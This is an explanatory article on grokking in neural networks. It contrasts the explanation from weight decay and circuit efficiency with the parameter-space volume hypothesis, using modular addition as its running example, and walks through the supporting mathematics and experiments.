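# Weight decay and circuit efficiency versus basin volume as explanations of which algorithm a neural network learns

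## What grokking is and what the two explanations try to explain

Grokking is a jump to high test accuracy that comes long after a neural network has fitted its training data. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps that reduce a measure of error on a set of examples (the training loss). When a network groks, its accuracy on examples outside the training set stays poor for thousands of steps after the training loss is close to zero, then climbs, often to 100%, while the training loss hardly changes. The network has switched from one way of getting the training examples right to another. Two competing explanations try to account for why it ends up with the second solution, one by the size of the parameters and the other by how much of the space of possible parameter settings each solution fills.

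Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They took tables of binary operations, such as addition or division modulo 97, trained a small network on part of each table, and tested whether it could predict the rest. In their best-known run, on division with half the table visible, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions they tried. But they left it out of the million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, which matters for any theory that relies on weight decay.

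### Adding modulo 113

Most later work uses the example of addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums (about 3,830) for training and the rest, about 8,900, for testing. Its network is a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, with a little over 220,000 parameters. The network receives the two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

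Training ran for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is also one training step because every step used the whole set. The network had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. All five runs from different random starting points showed this pattern, though the timing of the rise varied.

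For each pair the network puts out 113 logits, raw scores z(c), one for each possible answer c. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p(right answer) over the training pairs. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of log 113, or about 4.73. The loss depends only on the differences between logits. If the right answer has the highest logit on every pair, doubling all the logits lowers the loss without changing any answer. Scaling up the logits further keeps lowering the loss, but it never reaches zero. Larger logits usually require larger parameters.

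*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses "circuit" loosely to mean an internal mechanism of a network that maps inputs to logits. One network can contain several circuits. A memorising circuit gives the right answers only on the training pairs, much as a lookup table would. A generalising circuit implements addition modulo 113, so it is also right on pairs outside the training set.

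### The trigonometric algorithm

Nobody told the network how to add. By taking apart the weights of the trained transformer, Nanda and colleagues found that it does so by rotating around circles:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb) for a few frequencies wₖ = 2πk/113.
2. The middle layers multiply these and combine the products, using the school identity cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and its partner for the sine. Going past 113 just means going round the circle again, which takes care of the "modulo".
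3. The output weights rotate back by each candidate answer c and add up the frequencies.

The result is a formula for the logits, with a positive weight αₖ for each frequency:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency doesn't separate right from wrong answers well, because some wrong answers also score close to 1. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the two nearly cancel when added. The main run used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, their cosines add up to 5 at the right answer, about 1.4 at an answer off by 8, and about 2.6 at one off by 16.

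The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and the rest looks like noise, because replacing the network's logits with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten sine and cosine directions that the output weights use, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

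The term "generalising circuit" covers a family of circuits. Other random starts led to different sets of frequencies, with three or four frequencies instead of five. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers solve the task with either of two circular algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simpler two-layer networks, where each neuron settles on a single frequency. They proved, for a simplified version of the training dynamics, that the frequencies compete within each neuron and that the one with the largest starting magnitude and the best starting alignment wins. The random start therefore determines which frequencies a network uses, but it doesn't explain why the network uses frequencies at all instead of keeping its lookup table.

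### Memorisation, circuit formation, cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies in the final network, they used two measurements to track how much the network had relied on them at each point in training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the key frequencies from the logits, and it is high when the network depends on the trigonometric circuit. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything *except* those frequencies, and it is low when the circuit works well by itself.

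During the memorisation phase, which lasts until epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together because the network is fitting its data without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, and the sum of the squared parameters shrinks. The ordinary training and test losses stay flat, so training would appear to have stalled to anyone watching only those two curves. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of the squared parameters and the test loss both drop sharply, and the remains of the memorising circuit disappear. The jump in test accuracy therefore comes well after the network has built the mechanism responsible for it.

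Nanda and colleagues credit weight decay with driving both of the later phases. They point out that the squared parameters fall when their theory says they should, but this timing is only suggestive. They also found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a substitute for it. Later work on two-layer networks supports their view. He and colleagues describe memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, driven by competition between loss minimisation and weight decay, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats weight decay as a threshold for the trigonometric structure to form. These findings are hard to reconcile with the million-step run of Power and colleagues, which generalised without weight decay.

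### Parameter norm and weight decay

We write θ for the list of all parameters. The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, or the network's distance from zero in parameter space. Weight decay pulls θ towards zero and has two forms that people often treat as one.

In the first form it is a penalty. Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

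where α sets the strength. The slope of the penalty in the direction of any parameter is α times that parameter. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η (the step size) is then

θ ← (1 − ηα)θ − η × (gradient of the cross-entropy)

which shrinks every parameter by the same small proportion and then takes the usual step. The second form skips the penalty and writes the shrinkage directly into the update rule. For plain gradient descent the two are the same thing.

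For Adam, the optimiser from which most of these experiments start, they are not. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the pull towards zero as well, and parameters with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, therefore moved the shrinkage outside the division. Their optimiser is AdamW, and its update, in the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, is

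θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλθₜ

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the strength of the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimisers which rescale parameters unequally, no choice of α in the penalty reproduces decoupled decay. If the rescaling is held fixed, the decay does act like a penalty, but one that weights each squared parameter in proportion to the typical size of its gradient. Varma and colleagues reason with the simple penalty but train with AdamW, so their theory differs slightly from their experiments. Nanda and colleagues also train with AdamW.

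In the modulo-113 run, the learning rate η was 0.001 and the weight decay coefficient λ was 1, so weight decay removed 0.1% of every parameter at each step. A parameter that received no gradient would halve in about 690 steps, and by epoch 9,400 the direct contribution of the random starting values had shrunk more than ten-thousandfold. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that weights under decoupled decay amount to an average of recent updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which would be 1,000 here. A circuit therefore survives for many thousands of epochs because the gradient keeps rebuilding it.

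### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

The training set fixes about 3,830 cells of the addition table. Each of the other cells could hold any of 113 answers, so the number of complete tables that agree with the training data has more than 18,000 digits. Only one of those tables is the addition table. The network has over fifty parameters per training example, which is enough to memorise the training set, and it does so during the first 1,400 epochs.

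Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) formalize this in *A Survey on Grokking*. The zero-loss set contains all parameter settings that fit the training data as well as the true rule does. A smaller set inside it contains the settings that also do as well as the true rule on every possible input. Training loss is by definition the same across the zero-loss set, so it cannot steer a network from one part of the set to another.

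A toy model in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this. It has three parameters, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and must learn to add three numbers from a single example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any parameters that sum to 3 fit that example perfectly, so the zero-loss set is a plane. Both (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) lie on this plane, but (1, 1, 1) is the only point on it that adds correctly in general. In this model, training with weight decay first reaches the plane and then slides along it to the point nearest zero, which happens to be (1, 1, 1).

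Real networks never reach a loss of exactly zero, so the small remaining slope in the loss could still drive a change of algorithm. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments show, however, that a level or rising training loss is compatible with such a change. In 20 runs of a one-hidden-layer network on addition modulo 31, accuracy on unseen pairs went from zero to above 90% between updates 4,500 and 12,000. Over the same period, every training pair stayed correct and the training loss stayed level at a positive value, varying by less than 8%. In a small transformer, the training loss rose as the network generalised. The optimiser in these experiments takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, unlike AdamW, so the results show what can happen more than what usually does.

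A basin is a connected region of low loss around a solution. Some authors instead use the word for all the starting points from which training leads to a given place. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reserve "basin" for these starting points and call the low-loss region a neighbourhood. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) uses "basin of attraction" for the starting parameters that train to a given function. The low-loss region and the set of starting points may differ in size, since training could in principle reach a small low-loss region from a wide range of starting points.

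### The two answers

Bertolotti and Cazzola list eleven proposed mechanisms for grokking and point out that several could operate in the same training run. Two current ideas directly answer the question of which algorithm a network learns.

Varma and colleagues developed the efficiency explanation to account for grokking. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both fit the training data, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm. It also takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first. Because weight decay penalises parameter norm, training can then reduce the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. The network ends up with the algorithm that reaches low loss at the smallest norm.

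The volume explanation was proposed for generalisation in general before it was applied to grokking. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), solutions that generalise well fill much more of the low-loss part of parameter space than solutions that generalise poorly, so training is more likely to land in the larger region. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two forms of this idea. In the strong form, training amounts to a random draw from all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the data and by how likely they were beforehand. They think this is probably false of real networks. In their more cautious form, which compares only whole regions, the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the size of the neighbourhood that contains it, as measured before training.

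## The efficiency argument: how weight decay favours one circuit over another

The efficiency explanation starts from the fact that training with weight decay minimises the sum of cross-entropy and a norm penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, larger logits lower the cross-entropy but usually raise the penalty.

The gain from larger logits shrinks quickly. Suppose the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the 112 wrong ones by the same gap g, so that the loss is log(1 + 112e^(−g)). Widening the gap from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.56 to 0.005. Widening it from 10 to 15 can reduce the loss by at most 0.005. At some point the extra weight decay penalty outweighs the reduction in loss, and the parameters stop growing.

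Suppose the network contains two circuits that both get the training examples right. Varma and colleagues point out that the same balance applies to each circuit separately. Strengthening the circuit that produces larger logits for the same parameter norm reduces cross-entropy more and adds less to the penalty, so that circuit should be the stronger of the two when training converges.

### Three ingredients

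Grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but develops more slowly. Weight decay would leave the network relying on the memorising circuit if the generalising one were not more efficient, and the network would generalise from the start if the generalising circuit did not develop more slowly.

The theory doesn't explain why generalising circuits develop slowly, which Varma and colleagues list among their unsolved puzzles. There is some later evidence, though, that speed matters in the way their theory needs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares separate measurements of how long networks take to memorise and how long they take to generalise, and uses the model size at which the two times cross to predict where grokking begins. The capacity to memorise the data is apparently not enough for grokking, because gradient descent may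 not reach the memorising solution first.

### How the optimum divides the weight

Varma and colleagues make the argument precise with a simplified model. It contains several fixed circuits C₁, C₂, …, and training can change only the weight wᵢ ≥ 0 on each one. The network's logits are the sum Σ wᵢCᵢ. At wᵢ = 1, all the circuits produce logits of the same average size, and Pᵢ is the parameter norm that circuit i needs to produce logits of that size. A lower Pᵢ means a more efficient circuit.

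The model also needs a rule for the norm at other settings of w. Take a network with κ layers, no constant terms, and ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^κ. To multiply the output by w, the parameters therefore have to grow by a factor of w^(1/κ), so the scaled circuit has norm w^(1/κ)P. Training then minimises

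L(w) = cross-entropy(Σ wᵢCᵢ) + (α/2) Σ Pᵢ² wᵢ^(2/κ)

Their Theorem D.4 gives the minimum, assuming that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training examples. The cross-entropy then depends only on the total weight, so the remaining problem is to divide a given total among the circuits at the lowest penalty. The best division depends on whether κ is above or below 2.

When κ is below 2, the exponent 2/κ is greater than 1, so each extra unit of weight on a circuit costs more than the previous one. The first sliver of weight on any circuit costs almost nothing, and every circuit ends up with some. At the optimum, a little extra weight must cost the same wherever it goes. The cost of that extra weight is proportional to Pᵢ² wᵢ^((2−κ)/κ), and setting it equal across circuits gives

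wᵢ ∝ Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ))

When κ is greater than 2, each extra unit of weight on a circuit adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the weight. With κ = 3, for example, splitting a weight of 1 equally between two circuits with P = 1 gives a penalty 1.26 times as large as putting it all on one. At κ = 2, every unit on a given circuit adds the same amount, and moving weight to the circuit with the smaller P always lowers the total. So for any κ of 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.

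In their simulation, Varma and colleagues set P = 1 for the generalising circuit, P = 2 for the memorising circuit and κ = 1.2. The exponent is then 2.4/0.8 = 3, so the generalising circuit gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the memorising circuit. For a total weight of 1, and leaving out the common factor α/2, the penalty is 4 for the memorising circuit alone, 1 for the generalising circuit alone and 0.92 for the 8-to-1 mixture. Keeping some weight on the memorising circuit therefore reduces the penalty by about 8% compared with using the generalising circuit alone.

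The ratio is very sensitive to κ. With the same two norms, it would be 4 at κ = 1, 64 at κ = 1.5 and about 275 billion at κ = 1.9. The ratio doesn't depend on α, the strength of weight decay, which affects only the total weight.

### The simulation and its controls

The theorem describes where training should end up, but not how long it takes. To study the delay, Varma and colleagues simulated gradient descent on the two weights, with a hard-coded lookup table standing in for each circuit. Both tables give the right answers on the training examples, but on unseen examples only the generalising table does, while the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence.

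The experiment controlled the speed of learning by making each weight a product of two numbers, w = u × v, and training both by gradient descent. The gradient on u is proportional to v, so a small starting v slows early learning. Both circuits began with u = 0, but v was 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one, which made the first gradient on u 200 times smaller for the generalising circuit.

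The result looked like grokking. The memorising circuit grew first, the generalising circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500, and it then took over while the total norm fell. Varma and colleagues also ran two controls:

- They reversed the efficiencies, with P = 4 for the generalising circuit and P = 2 for the memorising one. The generalising circuit never grew, and the test loss stayed high. (By the theorem, the optimum would still give it an eighth of the memorising circuit's weight, but that is far too little to get unseen examples right.)
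- They equalised the speeds by starting both circuits at v = 1. The test loss fell together with the training loss, so there was no delay.

The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient to produce a grokking curve, which is all that Varma and colleagues claim for it. Both circuits are written in by hand, along with the fact that one is more efficient than the other, so the simulation does not model how a network discovers an algorithm.

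### Why memorising should cost more as the data grow

Varma and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why a generalising circuit would be more efficient in a real network. One network is trained with weight decay on D examples, and another is trained the same way on those examples plus one more. The second network can't be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would also have been the better solution for the original D examples, and training should have found it. On average, then, efficiency stays the same or falls as the dataset grows.

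Which of these happens depends on whether the first network already gets the new example right. If it does, nothing needs to change; otherwise, the network needs additional norm to correct the mistake. The trigonometric circuit for addition modulo 113 is right on every pair, so the norm it needs, P_gen, stays the same however many pairs are in the training set. A memorising circuit is wrong on nearly every new pair, so the norm it needs, P_mem(D), rises as the training set grows.

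For a handful of examples, a lookup table is presumably cheaper than a trigonometric adding machine. Since P_mem(D) rises and P_gen doesn't, the two should meet at some critical dataset size, where

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

The generalising circuit is more efficient above the critical dataset size, and the memorising circuit is more efficient below it. A task with few possible inputs may not have enough examples to reach this size. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network which has grokked should lose its generalisation if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, which they call ungrokking. They also predicted that a network trained near the critical size might settle at middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking.

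The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, α. In the model, the generalising circuit has (P_mem(D)/P_gen)^(2κ/(2−κ)) times the weight of the memorising one, which doesn't depend on α. Weaker decay should therefore make grokking take longer without changing the number of examples it requires. This prediction assumes that both circuits scale with the same κ. If they scaled with different powers, the circuit that is more efficient at small logits could be less efficient at large ones. Because weight decay controls how large the logits get, the critical size would then change with α.

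The thought experiment also assumes that training finds the most efficient solution for each dataset, which real training may not do. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept", because the random initialisation and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### How well the model fits a real transformer

The penalty splits into one term per circuit only if no two circuits share a parameter. Networks made of parallel subnetworks whose outputs are summed meet this condition by construction. For such networks, *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) proves that weight decay on subnetworks with L layers is equivalent to a constraint on the 2/L-norm of their output coefficients. Varma and colleagues' penalty has the same exponent when κ equals the number of layers, so the model should be in the winner-takes-all case with two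 or more layers.

Even a one-layer transformer multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row: the embedding, those of the attention layer, two more in the next layer, and the output weights. A simple count of these matrices puts κ well above 2, in which case one circuit should completely displace the other and a stable mixture of memorising and generalising should not occur. Yet Varma and colleagues saw a few networks settle at intermediate accuracy, which suggests a mixture and hence a κ below 2.

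Shared parameters might reconcile the two. If both circuits used the same embedding and middle layers and differed only in their output weights, scaling up one circuit would mean scaling a single layer. The penalty would then grow as the square of w, as it does for κ = 1, and the optimum would be a mixture. But this is a guess. The power law also began as a guess about real circuits, and measurements on trained networks have mostly disagreed with it, though confounders may be part of the reason.

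The argument also depends on the assumption that both circuits produce identical training logits. The trigonometric circuit gives some wrong answers fairly high logits, and a lookup table need not raise the same ones. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so a blend of two circuits that raise the logits of different wrong answers can have a lower loss than either circuit alone at the same total weight. This would favour mixtures even when κ is above 2.

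One of Varma and colleagues' own runs, on addition modulo 113, contradicts the assumption that the circuits are fixed. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm peaked. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the norm fell while both circuits' logits for the right answer rose. The circuits were becoming more efficient, possibly by shedding irrelevant parameters, so moving weight between them can explain only part of the fall in norm. By step 1,500 the generalising circuit had the larger logit, at step 3,500 the test loss began to fall, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well. The logits for each circuit are approximate, because Varma and colleagues had no direct measure of the memorising circuit. They attributed the trigonometric part of the logits to the generalising circuit and the remainder to the memorising one, which tends to overstate the generalising circuit when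 both are present.

A sharp transition also requires that no circuits fall between the two in efficiency and in how well they generalise. If such circuits existed, weight decay could move the network through them one at a time, and test accuracy would climb gradually. Modular arithmetic seems to meet this condition reasonably well. A language model probably doesn't, since it needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. None of these fits the training data alone, so their efficiency is hard even to define.

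### Sliding along the zero-loss set

A more general result avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't divide the network into circuits at all. After a network has fitted its training data, weak weight decay moves it along the zero-loss set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. *The Geometry of Grokking* contains a proof for smooth networks trained on squared error, in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay. It has three main steps:

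1. The network stays close to the zero-loss set. Training never increases the total of loss and penalty, so a network that starts on the set with norm ‖θ₀‖ can never reach a training loss above (α/2)‖θ₀‖². Making α small keeps the network as close to the set as one likes.
2. Close to the set, the loss hardly pushes the network along it. The slope of the loss is roughly its curvature times the distance from the set, and the curvature is zero in any direction that stays on the set. The slope therefore points almost straight back towards the set, and the error in that statement shrinks in proportion to the distance.
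3. Weight decay supplies the rest of the movement. It pulls towards zero, the loss cancels the part of the pull that would take the network off the set, and the part along the set remains.

The proof requires the set to have no singular points, such as places where it crosses itself, but for smooth networks this holds for almost every choice of training answers.

The most telling experiment in the same paper holds the training loss at zero to isolate the effect of reducing the norm. It simulates a two-layer network on addition modulo 37, with 70% of the pairs for training. At every step, the output layer is set to the smallest weights that fit the training answers exactly, and the first layer changes only to reduce the total norm. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps, then rose to 100% by about step 2,000. The first layer arranged the numbers in circles, as networks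 do after ordinary training. At least in this setting, reducing the norm while keeping the training loss at zero was enough to turn a memorising network into a generalising one.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, reached the same result independently and also derived the timing. In the limit of weak decay, the network first follows the path it would have taken without decay, until it reaches the set. It begins to slide noticeably at a time of order 1/α. They describe the slide as a Riemannian gradient flow of the norm, which means that the network reduces its norm while staying on a curved surface.

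Their clearest example is filling in the missing entries of a matrix. They took a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 (one built from only three independent patterns), revealed half its entries, and trained UVᵀ, a product of two larger-than-necessary factors, to match them. The training loss soon fell to zero, but the product was still the wrong matrix, with many patterns. From about time 100, all but three of the patterns began to fade, and by time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix.

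This is another form of Varma and colleagues' model at κ = 2. Because the product has two layers, the smallest squared norm that can produce a pattern is proportional to the pattern's strength, and the total penalty is lowest when the network uses only a few patterns. Here the separate circuits follow from minimising the norm and don't have to be assumed.

Boursier and colleagues prove only that the network approaches points where the norm can't fall any further to first order. Such a point may be only a local minimum, so training may not find the solution with the smallest norm. They also stress that their result is about optimisation and doesn't guarantee lower test error.

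### Classification and the length of the delay

Neither proof covers the cross-entropy loss that Varma and colleagues use. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity, so there is no set of finite zero-loss weights for training to move along.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) had already studied classification in a different way in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They assume a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, and they start it with parameters of very large scale s and weak weight decay. While the parameters are large, tiny changes in their direction are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the parameters roughly as s·e^(−αt), so they reach ordinary size at time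 (log s)/α. Lyu and colleagues prove that the network abruptly stops behaving like a linear model around that time.

For a task with two classes, it then approaches a solution (again, only to first order) to the problem of making ‖θ‖² as small as possible while keeping the right answer ahead by at least 1 on every training example. This is the efficiency criterion applied to the whole network. Scaling a homogeneous network up or down doesn't change any of its answers, so every classifier available at one norm is available at every other. The norm alone therefore can't separate memorising networks from generalising ones. The norm needed for a given lead can, so "small norm" has to mean small for a given lead.

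In all these accounts the delay grows as weight decay gets weaker. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, put a formula to it. They argue that the number of steps between memorisation and generalisation is proportional to

(1/ηλ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²)

where η and λ are the learning rate and decay coefficient as before, and the two norms are those of the network just after memorising and after generalising. In their experiments on modular arithmetic, the squared norm at memorisation was 7.5 to 28.5 times the later one. The delay scaled inversely with weight decay, as it should. On another task, sparse parity, the norm *rose* during training, and in 15 out of 15 runs there was no delay.

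The direction of these results fits the efficiency theory well, but the formula predicts actual times only roughly. With ηλ = 0.001, as in Nanda and colleagues' run on addition modulo 113, and a constant of proportionality of 1, norm ratios in that range give a wait of 2,000 to 3,400 steps, whereas the actual wait was more than 8,000. Truong and colleagues' own prediction method, which they tuned to their setting, is off by 35% on average. Their derivation also treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters near the memorising solution, under a condition on width that their transformers don't meet.

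### When the smallest norm generalises

Lyu and colleagues also built a case where norm minimisation does harm. Their network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, where each weight w is the difference of two squared parameters, u² − v². For a given w, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is |w|. Penalising the squares of the parameters therefore amounts to penalising the absolute values of the input weights, which favours solutions that use few inputs.

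Lyu and colleagues first gave the network a task where only 3 of 100,000 inputs matter, with 256 training examples. It fitted the training set, failed on new examples for a long time, and then jumped to 100% test accuracy. Next they chose a task where the answer depends on a broad combination of inputs, with 32 training examples. This time the network reached 100% test accuracy in the early, linear phase, but in the late phase its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. They call this drop misgrokking.

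Misgrokking is consistent with the efficiency theory, which only requires that weight decay favours the solution with the lower weight norm. In misgrokking, that solution is the wrong one. The link between low norm and good generalisation therefore comes from the match between the task and the architecture. The argument about dataset size explains why a lookup table needs a larger norm as the dataset grows, but it doesn't guarantee that the true rule is the alternative with the lowest norm.

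In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of norm affects test error in linear regression with more features than examples, as a nearly perfect fit to the training data becomes perfect. With a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, perfecting the fit brings no relative improvement in test error on clean data and increases it on noisy data. With penalties closer to absolute values, and a target that depends on few features, the test error can drop sharply while the training error barely changes. The drop gets steeper as the target depends on fewer features. In an extreme construction, a slight change in the penalty turns a solution that recovers the target exactly into one that does no better than predicting zero, though both fit the training data perfectly.

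Kur and colleagues penalise the coefficients of a one-layer model directly, so their results may not count against an explanation based on squared parameters in deeper networks. With two or more layers, the same squared penalty on the parameters can act like an absolute-value penalty on the function, as it does in the matrix and weighted-sum examples. Their results suggest that weight decay produces a sharp late gain only if depth has this effect and the target is sparse in whatever terms the network represents it.

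They also trained transformers on modular arithmetic and found that the late gain shrank as they scaled up the network's output, which they expected to weaken the preference for sparse solutions. They regard the agreement as only qualitative, because it isn't known in which representation a transformer's target would count as sparse. For addition modulo 113, the Fourier basis is an obvious candidate, since the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered used 5 of the 56 available frequencies.

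## The volume argument: why larger regions of parameter space should win

Many different parameter settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more of these settings than others. If training lands more or less at random among the settings that fit the data, it will usually land on a function that has many of them. Unlike the weight decay explanation, the volume explanation doesn't involve a penalty on the parameters.

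### The parameter-function map

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map that takes each parameter setting θ to the function the network computes with it. This parameter-function map is many-to-one. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it. If the parameters come at random from a fixed distribution, such as the Gaussian that many networks start from, each function f has a probability

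P(f) = probability that a random θ computes f

This is the volume of all the settings that compute f, measured under that distribution.

To see how P(f) varies, Valle Pérez and colleagues took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. Some functions came up many times in ten billion random draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have repeated. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1% for the most common one. If that pattern continues across all the functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though only the first ten could be observed in the sample.

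The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity mainly by how well a compression method could shorten the list of 128 outputs, and found that the probabilities stayed below a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b don't depend on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by a factor of 2^a.

This formula comes from a general result about input-output maps. The result shows that a biased map must favour simple outputs, but not that neural networks are biased, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They proved that the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, is biased. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations. If the weights are random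 and as likely to be negative as positive, the number of combinations that give a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only one function gives a 1 on no combinations, so it has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions give a 1 on exactly one combination, and their probabilities add up to 1/128. Many more functions give a 1 on half the combinations, so each of those is much rarer on average. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias, at least in infinitely wide networks.

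### From simple functions to correct ones

Training data eliminate every function that disagrees with them. For the functions that remain, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

where P(data) is the probability that random parameters fit every training example. The data don't change the odds between two functions that both fit. If the addition table is 10⁵⁰ times as probable as some particular memorising table before training, it is still 10⁵⁰ times as probable afterwards.

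But the correct table has to take up more volume than all the memorising tables combined. For addition modulo 113, more than 10^18,000 wrong tables agree with the training data, so the correct table fills half of the zero-loss set only if its region has more than 10^18,000 times the volume of the average wrong table's region. A ratio this large is possible because small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume in high dimensions. In a space with 220,000 parameters, a region that is 22% wider in every direction has about 10^19,000 times the volume.

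Another argument doesn't require counting the wrong functions. Pakman and colleagues explain it with a search that guesses parameters at random until they fit the data. If a random guess produces the true function with probability p, the search needs at most about 1/p guesses on average, since finding the true function would end it. In effect, the search chooses from a list of about 1/p functions. With enough training examples, a wrong function on such a short list is unlikely to fit all of them by luck.

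Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem of this kind to bound the test error. For a two-class task with n training examples, a random draw from the settings that fit the data has an expected error ε with

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(data)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

where the bound may fail for a fraction δ of training sets. Take n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If random parameters fit the training set with probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, the expected error is at most 9%. If the labels are coin flips, the probability is about 2^(−10,000), and the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing. For a convolutional network on two-class versions of standard image datasets, their estimated bound was 13.4% on handwritten digits and 48.5% on small photographs. The trained networks' actual errors were 2.3% and 32.0%, so the bounds are loose but put the tasks in the right order.

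All of this favours simple functions, which helps the network generalise only if the true rule is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small seven-input network on complex functions, it generalised poorly. The bound also rests on what they call an informal assumption, that training picks almost uniformly among the parameter settings with zero training error.

### Three claims that share a name

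People use "volume hypothesis" for at least three different claims:

- Training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at θ is proportional to ρ(θ)exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density before training and L is the total loss on the training set.
- Training chooses between basins in proportion to their prior measure, whatever it does inside each basin.
- Most of the zero-loss set generalises.

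The posterior claim and the basin claim are about training, and neither implies that the trained network will generalise. The claim about the zero-loss set is about the architecture and the task, and does not depend on training. Explaining why trained networks generalise requires the zero-loss claim together with one of the claims about training.

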